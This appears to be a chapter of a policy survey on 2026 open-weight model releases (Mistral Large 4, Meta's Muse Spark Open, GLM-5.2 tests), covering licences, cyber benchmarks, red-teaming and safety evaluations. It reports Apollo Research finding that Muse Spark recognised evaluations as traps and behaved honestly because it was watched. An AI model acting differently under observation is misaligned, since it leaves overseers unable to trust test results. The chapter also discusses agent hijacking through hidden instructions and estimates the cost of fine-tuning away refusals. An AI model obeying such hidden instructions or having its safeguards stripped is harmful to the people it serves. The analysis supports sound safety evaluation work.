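Liesenfeld accepted that Large 3 filled a gap for a high-performing European model and would help organisations keep control of their data. But he objected that nobody can properly evaluate a model, or test whether it complies with the rules, without knowing what went into it. He also argued that Mistral's publicity takes attention from smaller projects that publish more. He found this especially jarring because Mistral had recently signed an Open Source Initiative letter championing open data.

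The point about evaluation is partly right. Anyone with the weights can test Large 3 on newly written questions without seeing the training data. But when a model does well on public test questions, outsiders can't tell whether its training data included the answers. They also can't check whether Mistral used copyrighted or personal material, or whether it removed dangerous texts on subjects such as virology. Removing those texts matters for safety because a model's lack of dangerous knowledge is one of the few protections that might still work after its weights are published.

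Liesenfeld's example of a better approach was Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative, led by the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL. Its developers provide access to the training data as well as the weights. The index's April 2026 list, which appears to run from most to least open, ranks Apertus fourth among more than 120 models and Large 3 in the bottom quarter, below gpt-oss. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as Large 3, so the two are not direct substitutes. A public body that has to account for its data might prefer Apertus, while a company that wants the strongest model it can run itself would probably choose Large 3.

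### The size of Large 4

Reports differ on how many of Large 4's trillion parameters are active. *Introducing Mistral Large 4*, Mistral AI's announcement of the preview, gave 49 billion, while most reports of the final release gave 52 billion. Both figures are correct. *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that each token uses 49 billion parameters, or 52 billion including the embeddings and the output layer, which convert tokens into numbers and back, so the higher figure doesn't mean that Mistral enlarged the model between preview and release.

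Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* that training took two months and drew about 10 megawatts. If all 3,800 chips ran throughout, training took about 5.5 million chip-hours, more than two and a half times what OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120b on an older, slower chip.

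Cornelißen concludes that most teams need a data centre or must pay a host to run Large 4. The standard version needs eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, according to documentation that Cornelißen cites. Stanciuc reports that four B200s or B300s are enough for the compressed version.

### Three weeks behind an interface

Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4 through its own interface on 6 October 2026 and announced that the weights would follow at the end of the month. Franzen reported a target date of 27 October. Mistral published the weights on 29 October.

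Mistral said it was waiting because it had not finished the model's reinforcement learning and because it wanted outsiders to red-team the model (attack it or try to misuse it to find its weaknesses). Security companies, vetted partners and state authorities received a version with less moderation and more hacking ability than the public one.

That training raised Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can complete programming work through a computer's command line, from 28 to 41 per cent. The model also wrote 30 per cent fewer tokens, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight*. Early testers had asked for more control over how long the model thinks, so Mistral added low and medium settings to the existing high one. It also cut the listed price by about half, from $1.36 to $0.70 per million input tokens and from $4.18 to $2.10 per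 million output tokens. Deccan Chronicle's *Mistral AI Publicly Releases Large 4, Targets Cybersecurity Users* (2026), a Reuters report, includes Mistral's statement that tests with governments and companies helped improve the model's performance, but quotes no safety finding from the testing.

The two reasons for the delay conflicted. Mistral was making the model more capable while the red-teamers were looking for dangers, so at least some of them tested a weaker version than the one it released. To be confident in the findings, Mistral would have had to repeat the most important tests on the final weights. It did repeat its own measurement of refusals, but it is unclear whether outsiders tested the final version.

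Mistral also announced a release date for the weights before the three weeks of testing began. The tests could still have led to corrections, and in principle to a postponement, but Mistral does not appear to have said what result would have made it withhold the weights. OpenAI, by contrast, had postponed gpt-oss for further tests and had stated a danger level, although it did not publish the exact thresholds.

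Even so, the preview gave security companies three weeks to find and repair flaws using the model while attackers had only the moderated version. How many flaws they repaired in that time is unknown.

### A licence that reserves hosting for Mistral

Mistral announced the preview before saying what the licence would allow. It later chose the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License, a modified form of the permissive MIT licence. People may use, change, retrain and redistribute Large 4, commercially or not. However, companies that sell "model as a service", directly or through an affiliate, need a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use.

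Under these terms, a company sells model as a service if outsiders reach the model through an interface or hosted endpoint and have "meaningful" control over the inputs, settings or training data. Cornelißen writes that a company may, without asking Mistral, run Large 4 for its own programmers or sell software in which the model performs a fixed function, but it may not offer customers the bare model. He finds the boundary unclear for products in which customers can write almost any prompt, because the licence doesn't define how much control is meaningful.

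Mistral had already tried another restriction a week after Large 3, when it released its coding model Devstral 2 under a modified MIT licence. The licence, which Willison (2025) called "janky", gives no rights to anyone whose company or employer has global revenue of more than $20 million a month. Mistral described the model as "open-source and permissively licensed", but a licence that excludes large companies doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. Large 4's licence doesn't meet it either.

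| Model | Date | Licence | Who needs a separate agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | Apache 2.0 | Nobody |
| Large 2 | July 2024 | MRL | Commercial users |
| Large 3 | December 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Nobody |
| Devstral 2 | December 2025 | Modified MIT | Companies with revenue above $20 million a month |
| Large 4 | October 2026 | Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License | Companies that sell access to hosted models |

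Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 also restricts hosts, but only those above a revenue threshold. Mistral's licence has no threshold, so a small European host needs permission just as Amazon or Microsoft does. However, Mistral's licence places fewer conditions on ordinary products. Moonshot requires very large products to display the model's name, while Mistral only asks people who redistribute the weights to include the licence notice.

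The restriction appears to serve a commercial purpose more than a safety one. Under Apache 2.0, competitors can sell access to Large 3 without paying Mistral. The restriction could also improve safety if Mistral's agreements required hosts to filter requests and block abusive customers, but there is no sign that they do.

### How Large 4 compares with its rivals

Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding, and the company's figures support a narrow lead on some tests. Large 4 trails the best Chinese models on broader ability. At its release, it scored 26 points on the Intelligence Index, which the research company Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests.

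| Test | Large 4 | Best open-weight rival shown | A closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index v5 (general ability) | 26 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, 32 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 59 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (quality of code changes) | 19.7% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 19.3% | Claude Opus 5.5, 46% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 41% | GLM-5.3, 40% | Mythos 5.1, 60.9% |
| Cyber Index (finding and repairing flaws) | 51% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 57% | No comparable figure |

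Leads of less than one or two points could easily be chance, and they depend on the software around the model. Franzen found that most of the rival scores in Mistral's preview charts matched public sources, but that a public leaderboard showed different results when it used the best published set-up for each model. Blind comparisons by the company Surge offer some independent support. Graders preferred Large 4's code to GLM-5.3's and Kimi K3's in 64 per cent of cases, but preferred Claude Opus 5.5's to Large 4's in 78 per cent.

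Any lead Mistral had was also brief. When Mistral published the weights, Moonshot was already planning to release Kimi K3.1 Pro within a week. That model reportedly scored 67 per cent on Terminal-Bench.

### What the vulnerability test measures

In October, Mistral reported that the preview version scored 82 per cent on a cybersecurity test in which a model has to reproduce a real flaw in open-source software and then repair it. No other model scored higher. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, two of the strongest closed models, scored close to zero because they refused the task.

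The test appears to be CyberGym-E2E, part of Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index. It uses memory-safety bugs, which let a program read or write memory it shouldn't touch. The model must reproduce a bug by constructing an input that triggers it, then fix the program without breaking anything else.

A score on this test depends on willingness as well as skill:

score = share of tasks attempted × share of attempted tasks solved

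A model that can solve 90 per cent of the tasks but refuses 98 per cent of them would score 0.02 × 0.90, or just under 2 per cent. A weaker model that can solve 79 per cent and refuses none would score 79 per cent. The scores are therefore almost useless for judging which model is better at the work. Astra is an extreme case, since OpenAI rates it Critical in cybersecurity.

The comparison is a fair measure of what an ordinary customer can get done. Mistral argues that defenders often have to prove a flaw is real before anyone will fix it, and that a model is no use to them if it refuses to help with this. Hugging Face had the same problem when it responded to a breach in July 2026. Publishing the model is one remedy, but the developer of a closed model can instead relax its refusals for defenders it has vetted, as Mistral itself did during the preview.

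This willingness also helps attackers. An input that triggers a bug is often a step towards a working attack, and the model has no way to detect how the person asking will use it. If closed models refuse the task, an attacker gains more from Large 4 than a comparison of skill alone would suggest. Mistral replies that attackers increasingly trick closed models into helping them anyway. To the extent that this is true, the near-zero scores exaggerate the gap for attackers as well.

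Marginal risk is better measured against other open-weight models. By the time of its release, Large 4 scored 79 per cent on CyberGym-E2E, level with MiMo-V2.6-Pro from China's Xiaomi and just ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 76. On the overall Cyber Index, it ranked third among the open-weight models in Mistral's own chart, behind those two. An attacker who already had them would gain little from Large 4, at least on the skills the index covers. That would have been a reasonable argument for publishing, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim by Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, that Large 4 is "the best open-weight model on cyber".

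These scores should be treated with caution for two other reasons. GLM-5.3 scored 29 per cent on CyberGym-E2E, while a related version, GLM-5.3 Flash, scored 74 per cent. A gap this large suggests that refusals or the test's set-up, and not just ability, affected the results for open-weight models too. Although Mistral reported massive improvements in defensive cybersecurity after three more weeks of training, its published score on what seems to be the same test fell from 82 to 79 per cent, a change that may be noise.

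Mistral also reported that the preview solved 93 per cent of Cybench, or about 37 of its 40 exercises. These come from past security competitions, whose participants often publish their solutions. Liesenfeld's objection applies here because, without documentation of the training data, nobody outside Mistral can tell how many of these solutions the model was trained on.

### What Mistral published about the safety of Large 4

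Mistral published more about the safety of Large 4 than it had when it announced Large 3. Its main result was how often the model refused malicious hacking requests from three public collections, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm. The final version refused 96.6 per cent on average, up from 95 per cent for the preview. Kimi K3 refused 94 per cent, GLM-5.3 87 per cent and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 51 per cent. Mistral called Large 4's rate the highest it had measured among open models, but its chart of the results omits the two models that beat Large 4 on the Cyber Index.

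The test shows that the unmodified model usually refuses openly malicious requests, which provides some protection against careless or unskilled users. It doesn't show how the model responds when an attacker describes the same work as defence, and Mistral advertises that the model does defensive work without unnecessary refusals.

The figure also applies only while the refusals remain in place, and OpenAI's work on gpt-oss showed that further training can remove them. Large 4 is much bigger than gpt-oss, but an attacker with the million-dollar budget that OpenAI assumed could still afford to train it. Full fine-tuning needs about 16 terabytes of memory, or 114 H200 chips, which would cost about $8,200 a day at $3 per chip per hour. Low-rank adaptation would cost far less.

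Mistral does not appear to have published a worst-case fine-tuning test of Large 3 or Large 4, any results on biological or chemical weapons, or the findings of the red-teamers who tried the preview. Some of this work may exist in documents that Mistral prepares for regulators under the European Union's AI Act. The company has also promised a detailed technical report on Large 4. The outside assessments in its announcement come from organisations that vouch for Large 4's usefulness. For example, the American consultancy Booz Allen found that, on its internal test, the model detected as many flaws in source code as other leading models.

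According to Cornelißen, Mistral acknowledged that it had observed since the preview that the model could make attacks on other people's systems easier, and it planned to strengthen the safeguards over the coming months. But the changes will reach downloaded copies only if users install a new version. If Mistral knew of the problem before 29 October, it could have strengthened the safeguards first. Someone could still have removed them later, but misuse would have been harder for people who don't know how to do that.

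### Sovereignty, control and sales

Mistral's first argument for publishing weights is that it protects customers from losing access to a model. Stock told Nolan that "business continuity" is the main request from customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare, who worry that a supplier could cut off a closed model. This had happened in June 2026, when an American export-control order forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for nearly three weeks. With published weights, Stock said, "it's impossible to cut off access". In Ortiz's *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in* (2026), Lample said that a company can build its security defences around an open-weight model without fearing that the developer will suddenly withdraw it.

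Mistral presents Large 4 as a matter of European sovereignty. It trained the model in Europe, included every official EU language, and runs a hosted version itself under European law. In Dotson's *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4* (2026), Mensch argues more broadly that open models prevent a few companies from controlling the most advanced AI. He adds that his company has raised only about $6 billion in three years, while others have raised hundreds of billions.

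The independence is partial. Mistral trained the model on chips from Nvidia, an American company, and customers need similar chips to run it. The United States could restrict sales of new chips, but a European ministry that already owned the chips and had the weights could keep working, which a customer of Anthropic could not do in June.

Stock also questioned whether companies should trust Chinese open-weight models. He said China might restrict their export, and someone could alter a model so that it leaks a company's secrets. By the same reasoning he applied to Large 4, export controls would not affect weights that people had already downloaded, although they could cut off later versions. Hidden behaviour is a legitimate worry, but it applies to any model whose training outsiders cannot inspect. Mistral says Large 4 has a "clear lineage", but customers would need the kind of documentation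 Liesenfeld had asked for to verify this.

Publishing its models' weights also brings Mistral business. Free weights attract users, some of whom will later pay the company to host the models or help adapt them to their own data and tasks. Mistral trained Large 4 with the same tools that customers can use through its Mistral Forge service, so releasing the model advertises that service.

The new licence protects that income, but it also weakens the promise of independence for smaller customers. A bank with its own data centre can run Large 4 for as long as it likes. A firm that can't afford eight B300 chips has to use Mistral's service or a host that has an agreement with Mistral. With Large 3, the same firm could move to any host willing to run it.

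## Meta's Muse Spark Open and the other American releases of 2026

Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026 but kept a stronger model closed. Mistral, by contrast, published the weights of its strongest model at the end of that month. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion total parameters, 42 billion of them active. It is a version of a model that Meta already hosted, with extra safety training because other people would run it without Meta's filters. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, called it the strongest American open-weight model of the time by quite some margin.

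### From Llama 4 to a closed model

Meta released its first mixture-of-experts models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, in April 2025. Scout had 109 billion total parameters and Maverick had 400 billion, and both used 17 billion for each token. Meta's terms gave no rights to individuals living in the European Union or companies based there, although Europeans could use products that others had built on the models. Meta had said in 2024 that it would not release models in the EU that handled images as well as text, because European regulation was unpredictable, and both Llama 4 models handled images.

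That exclusion limited lawful use of Llama 4 in Europe much more than access to it, because anyone there who ignored the terms could run a copy that somebody else had uploaded.

Llama 4 damaged Meta's reputation. According to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, critics alleged that the training data contained benchmark answers, and Meta then reorganised its AI laboratories. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of the data company Scale AI and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. The next month Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in an essay on "personal superintelligence" that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

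Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new laboratory, on 8 April 2026 without the weights. It used the model in its own products and offered selected partners a private preview through an API. Fortune (2026) noted that this made Muse Spark even more proprietary than rivals' paid models, which any customer could buy. Meta said it hoped to open-source later versions, and Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) quotes a post in which Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open-source models.

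The Next Web (2026) suggested a commercial reason, that Meta was trying to catch up and would lose an advantage by publishing its improvements. Meta did not give this reason itself, but it fits the timing better than a safety explanation does, since Meta was already talking about publishing later versions, which would presumably be more capable.

The closed release worried the many developers who had built products on Llama. They could keep using Llama because they had its weights, but they could no longer count on Meta to publish the weights of a better model.

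### The return to open weights

Meta changed course again in August. It published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model derived from Muse Spark, under Apache 2.0, and promised the weights of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks. Zuckerberg published an essay of more than 6,000 words at the same time. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) describes the release as an attempt to set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop proprietary models. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* gives the more practical explanation that the cost of running AI had surged and businesses wanted control over their models.

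Meta released the promised weights about nine weeks later, as Muse Spark Open. A few days earlier, it had announced two more capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and kept both closed.

| Date | Model | How people can use it | Licence for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Download | Llama 4 licence, with the EU exclusion |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Meta's products; private preview for partners | Not published |
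| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Download | Apache 2.0 |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder and Wonder Full | Only through Meta | Not published |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Download, or through several hosts | Muse Model License |

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents the release as a matter of freedom to run advanced models anywhere, including at home, and adds that open weights help safety research across the field. Wang's reasons were more national. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that he expects open-source AI to dominate the industry and wants the centre of its development to stay in the United States. He also expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open, and would welcome that.

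As for Wonder, Wang said that Meta generally doesn't open-source its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Kitson contrasts this with Zuckerberg's recent suggestion that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. Taken at face value, Zuckerberg's argument applies to Wonder too. Meta's practice is easier to defend as a policy of keeping its newest models closed and publishing older ones once they matter less competitively and their risks are better known.

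Muse Spark Open also had something like a staged release, because Meta launched the hosted Muse Spark 1.2 in August. For two months, the company could watch how people misused the model while it still controlled access. It is unclear whether Meta learned anything that changed the October version.

### A trillion-parameter class of model on a desk

Meta and Apple prepared Muse Spark Open to run on two Mac Studio desktop computers with Apple's M5 Ultra chip. Each machine's graphics processor can use up to 512 GB of memory, or 1,024 GB in total. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights take 816 GB, leaving about 200 GB for the text being processed.

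Speed depends mainly on the active parameters. The chip can read 1.2 terabytes per second, so it needs about 35 milliseconds to read 42 GB of active weights. If the two machines take turns, with each handling half the layers, they can generate at most about 29 tokens a second, or around 20 English words. Meta tried the set-up on real work, including fixing bugs in an iPhone app and editing video.

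Compressed versions of the model need less memory. Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, a converted copy that was on Hugging Face by the day of the release, comes with instructions for a version compressed to roughly 4 bits per weight. At exactly 4 bits, the weights would take up 408 GB and fit on one Mac Studio.

This weakens the argument that size limits misuse of the largest models. Someone who runs a model at home needs neither a data centre nor an account with a cloud company, which might notice what the customer is doing. Size still offers some protection, because two desktop computers are fast enough for one patient user but not for an operation that sends millions of requests. They also can't fully retrain the model, which takes about 13 terabytes of memory at 16 bytes per parameter, or 93 H200 chips. However, the owner of the two desktop computers could download a version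 that a better-equipped group had retrained.

### What Meta changed for the open version

A hosted model can be less strict about doubtful requests because Meta's filters may catch them, but with a downloaded copy, all refusals must come from the model itself unless whoever runs it adds filters.

Meta therefore gave Muse Spark Open additional safety post-training, meaning further training after the model had learned its general abilities. *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), by Meta's PyTorch team, describes the aim as making the model more resistant to misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails". The model card, which Lambert quotes, still recommends that deployers use the model as part of a larger system, with extra guardrails suited to the purpose.

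The training should reduce harm from users who download the model and type a dangerous request, and from businesses that neglect to add filters. The advice helps businesses that want to prevent misuse of their own service. A hospital that uses the model to summarise records might block all requests about weapons, while a security company would need a looser filter, and Meta couldn't have built both choices into one set of weights.

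Neither measure offers much protection against an attacker who retrains the model, as OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss. Nothing in Meta's announcement suggests that its training is harder to undo.

On the day it released Muse Spark Open, Meta also supported fine-tuning the model on examples and training it with reinforcement learning in its TorchTitan software. Legitimate customers need these tools to adapt the model, and a skilled attacker could have written equivalents. Still, providing them saved attackers some engineering work, and any estimate of what attackers could do with the model should assume they have good software.

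### What Meta's safety documents measured

The most detailed results concern the hosted models. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control (the danger that a model acts against its operators' wishes). Meta judged the remaining risk acceptable for use in its Meta AI assistant. It credited the model's refusals of weapons requests to filtered training data, safety training and guardrails outside the model. It also found that the model lacked the independent ability or dangerous tendencies required for Meta's threat scenarios in cybersecurity and loss of control.

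In June 2026 Meta assessed a version of Muse Spark that reasons for longer before it answers. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, tests without safeguards could not rule out "high risk" in chemistry and biology, as with the original Muse Spark. Meta concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower", but it based that judgement on the model being used as a chat interface within Meta AI.

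Of the three protections Meta had credited, the data filtering and the safety training stay in the open version's weights, but the outside guardrails are gone unless someone replaces them. The extra training is presumably meant to make up for this loss. To show that it does, Meta would have to test the open version against people who try to remove the training.

Meta says it evaluated Muse Spark Open for the most severe risks and that the model met the release thresholds in the company's Superintelligence Scaling Framework. It also reports strong safeguards in every risk category it measured. The announcement refers readers to the model card for detailed results and doesn't mention worst-case fine-tuning. Given the April and June findings, Meta's claim that the model met its thresholds needs more explanation than it would for a model with no such history. Those findings don't prove that the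 October model is dangerous, since Meta may have changed the training data or gathered better evidence.

The weights were already available when Meta promised a full evaluation report "soon", so outside experts who find a serious mistake in that report can influence only the next release. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, on an earlier hosted version, runs to more than 110 pages, so the company clearly can produce such a report.

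Two outside tests of the original Muse Spark are also hard to apply to the open version. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* describes one, a benchmark of 5,874 scenarios in which a model under pressure, such as a shortage of resources, can choose between safe and dangerous tools. Muse Spark chose the dangerous tools less often than other leading models. The benchmark measures what a model tends to do, regardless of whether it has the skill to succeed. That is useful to a company that will run the model unchanged, but an attacker can train the model to behave differently.

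Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined a version of Muse Spark from shortly before the April launch and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen in any model. Muse Spark often identified a scenario as a trap and reasoned that it should behave honestly because someone was testing it. Good results in such tests may therefore overstate how well the model behaves in ordinary use, which Meta can't observe when people run downloaded copies.

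### Whether the safety training cost anything

Muse Spark Open appeared after the hosted Muse Spark 1.3 and was less capable. Lambert thinks Meta probably started from Muse Spark 1.2, as Wang had said in August that it would. He considers this far more likely than what he says many observers suspected, that Meta had "broken" the model with safety training. The open version scored only one point below 1.2 on the Artificial Analysis index of general ability.

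That is probably the right comparison, but it isn't controlled. A one-point difference could be chance, and Meta may have changed other things between the two versions. A general index would also miss some likely drawbacks of the extra training. If the training made the model refuse legitimate questions from virologists or security engineers, its scores in mathematics and ordinary programming would hardly change. Meta could settle this by testing the same model before and after the training, on both harmful questions and harmless ones in sensitive fields.

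Lambert placed the open version above the Chinese model GLM-5.2, near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) reports Meta's claim that the model rivals leading Chinese products and sometimes beats them. These accounts are compatible, because a model can lead on particular tests and trail overall. If Lambert's ranking is right, the release added little to the general ability available to attackers, who already had GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. The ranking is weaker evidence about ability in chemistry and biology, where Meta's own concerns lay.

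### The licence

Muse Glimmer has a standard permissive licence, but Muse Spark Open has a custom one with four main conditions, which Lambert summarises.

- **Revenue.** Companies that earn more than $20 million a month across their whole business need a separate agreement with Meta to deploy the model.
- **Branding.** Products that use the model must display "Built with Muse".
- **Use.** Everyone who uses the model must accept Meta's acceptable-use policy.
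- **Outputs.** The conditions extend to altered versions of the model and to the text it produces.

Llama 4 also had a size limit, but it applied only to the handful of technology giants whose products had more than 700 million monthly users. The new limit of $20 million a month, or $240 million a year, covers many ordinary companies. It is also broader than Moonshot's condition for Kimi K3, which applies to firms that sell access to the model. Under Meta's terms, a supermarket chain that puts Muse Spark Open in its customer app might need permission even though it doesn't sell access to the model. Lambert notes that the licence does allow internal research and applications.

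The condition on outputs could cause the most confusion. Developers often use one model's answers to train another, and Lambert says it is legally unclear whether they can safely do so with Muse Spark Open. If a university uses the model to generate worked mathematics problems and publishes them, a start-up that trains on them may become subject to Meta's conditions without ever downloading the model.

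Lambert, who favours simple licences, expects that many people will ignore the terms and that Meta will pursue only flagrant violations. He also thinks such licences are an unnecessary risk for a company that wants to win users back, although these licences haven't so far determined which models people adopt.

### What a use policy can do once copies circulate

A company that hosts a model can enforce its use policy by monitoring users and banning accounts. Meta can't do either once people run their own copies of Muse Spark Open. It can end someone's right to use the model, but the files on that person's computer will still work.

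Meta can still enforce the policy to some extent against companies it can identify. Baseten, Fireworks AI, Groq, Together AI and several others offered the model from the first day, and they have contracts, reputations and business with Meta to protect. If one of them served a customer running large-scale fraud, Meta could demand that it stop. Meta could also require filtering and identity checks in the separate agreements that larger hosts need. That would restore some hosted safeguards for customers who rent the model, though there is no sign that Meta has done it.

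Sites that store model files are another point of control. Meta can ask Hugging Face to remove a copy that someone has retrained for a forbidden purpose, and the policy gives it clear legal grounds to do so. People who already had the copy could still post it elsewhere under another name, without the policy attached. The system works when people cooperate, as Unsloth did by putting the Muse licence label on its converted copy and listing Meta among the tags, but a criminal has no reason to do the same.

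Meta had a similar branding rule for Llama and Moonshot has one for Kimi, and Lambert says that almost no one complies. Anyone can check for a missing label, but it is much harder to discover what someone does with a model on a private computer. A rule restricting private use will therefore probably have even less effect on people who want to break it.

A use policy may also help in court after harm has occurred, but it does not justify publishing a model that would otherwise be too dangerous.

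### American developers have no common policy

The start-up Reflection announced its first model, Beam, in the same week that Meta released Muse Spark Open. Lambert calculated that without these two models, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. He judged that together they had roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese models. Meta's lead among American developers was brief, and by 3 December Raschka ranked Amazon's Ergo as the best American open-weight model. He put Ergo about six months behind the best closed models, roughly twice as far behind them as Kimi K3.1 Pro was.

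Reflection's main purpose is to release open-weight models. When it raised $2 billion in October 2025, its founders said that Chinese models would become the world's standard unless an American laboratory offered an open alternative. They planned to publish weights but keep most of their training data and methods private. Reflection announced Beam's test scores before it published the weights, as Mistral had done with Large 4. In the meantime, Meta released a stronger model.

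Nvidia publishes more of its work. When it announced the Nemotron 3 family in December 2025, it released training data and recipes as well as the weights of the smallest model. It described the largest, Ultra, as having about 500 billion total parameters and up to 50 billion active, which is fewer in total than Muse Spark Open but slightly more active. Nvidia earns its money from chips, so it benefits when more organisations run models themselves, whoever made them. It therefore gives up much less by publishing its methods than Meta or OpenAI would.

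Thinking Machines, founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, had a different interest in publishing Inkling. Its first product, Tinker, is a service for fine-tuning open-weight models, and Tinker's customers need good weights to start from. Amazon rents out computers and sells access to its own and other companies' models, so it too can profit from a model it gives away.

Anthropic does not publish the weights of its frontier models. OpenAI published gpt-oss in 2025 but has kept its stronger models closed, as Meta does with Wonder. An American company that wants to run a model on its own machines can therefore choose among several domestic suppliers, but it cannot run the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta that way.

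## Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3: what testers found

In October 2026 Lambert ranked two Chinese models, Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI and GLM-5.3 from Z.AI, above the best American open-weight model. Anyone can download both, so tests of them show what attackers, as well as customers, can do with a published model near the frontier. Government institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan have run such tests, mostly of hacking ability, as have Anthropic and the security company Irregular. Several of these testers started with GLM-5.2, which Z.AI had released on 16 June.

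### GLM-5.2 and the British estimate of the lag

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. It published its first estimate of capability lag in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, each a candidate for the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, and looked for older closed models that had done about as well.

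Most of the evidence came from 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill such as breaking into a website or working out how a program functions without its source code. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security training, and the hardest 8 need more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Both open-weight models matched the same closed models when UK AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed up to 50 million tokens for each task.

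UK AISI also tested models on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The model starts with access to one part of the network and has to complete a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the strongest closed models at hacking.

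UK AISI concluded that the lag was four to seven months. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few simulated networks. Testers also can't tell from a stalled run whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long task. The networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-guarded company. But the institute did not try to get the best possible performance from the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also warns against applying the results to other dangers, such as biological weapons.

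GLM-5.2 matched only closed models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. The estimate therefore couldn't show how soon an open-weight model would make the same jump.

### The American tests of GLM-5.2

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, reached a similar result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model level with Opus 4.6 in hacking and with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability, which puts the lag at about four months for hacking and six months overall. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so its findings apply to the model anyone can download, not just to Z.AI's hosted service.

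CAISI combines its benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates a difficulty for each task and an ability for each model, so it can compare models that did not all attempt the same tasks. On its scale, every 400 points of ability multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten:

odds for the stronger model = odds for the weaker model × 10^(difference in points ÷ 400)

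Suppose the weaker model solves a task one time in five. Its odds of success are 1 to 4, or 0.25. A model 400 points above it has odds of 2.5, or a 71 per cent chance of success. A model 200 points above it has a 44 per cent chance.

One of CAISI's benchmarks, ExploitBench, became the main point of comparison for later models. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. Software runs the attack and checks for 16 signs of success, from crashing V8 to arbitrary code execution, which means making V8 run any code the attacker chooses. A model's score is the share of these signs it achieves, averaged over the flaws.

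GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent, against 38.1 for Opus 4.8 and 57.2 for Mythos Preview. So a model could be only four months behind and still score less than half as much as the best closed model, because the closed models had improved so much in that time.

CAISI's findings on agent hijacking were more favourable. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in an email or document so that a model working for someone else will carry them out. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. The model also withstood new attacks better than other open-weight models, though not as well as the American closed ones. In biology, CAISI measured how often and in how much detail the model answered sensitive questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models and fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the results give little idea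 of how much the model would help someone trying to make a weapon.

### Kimi K3

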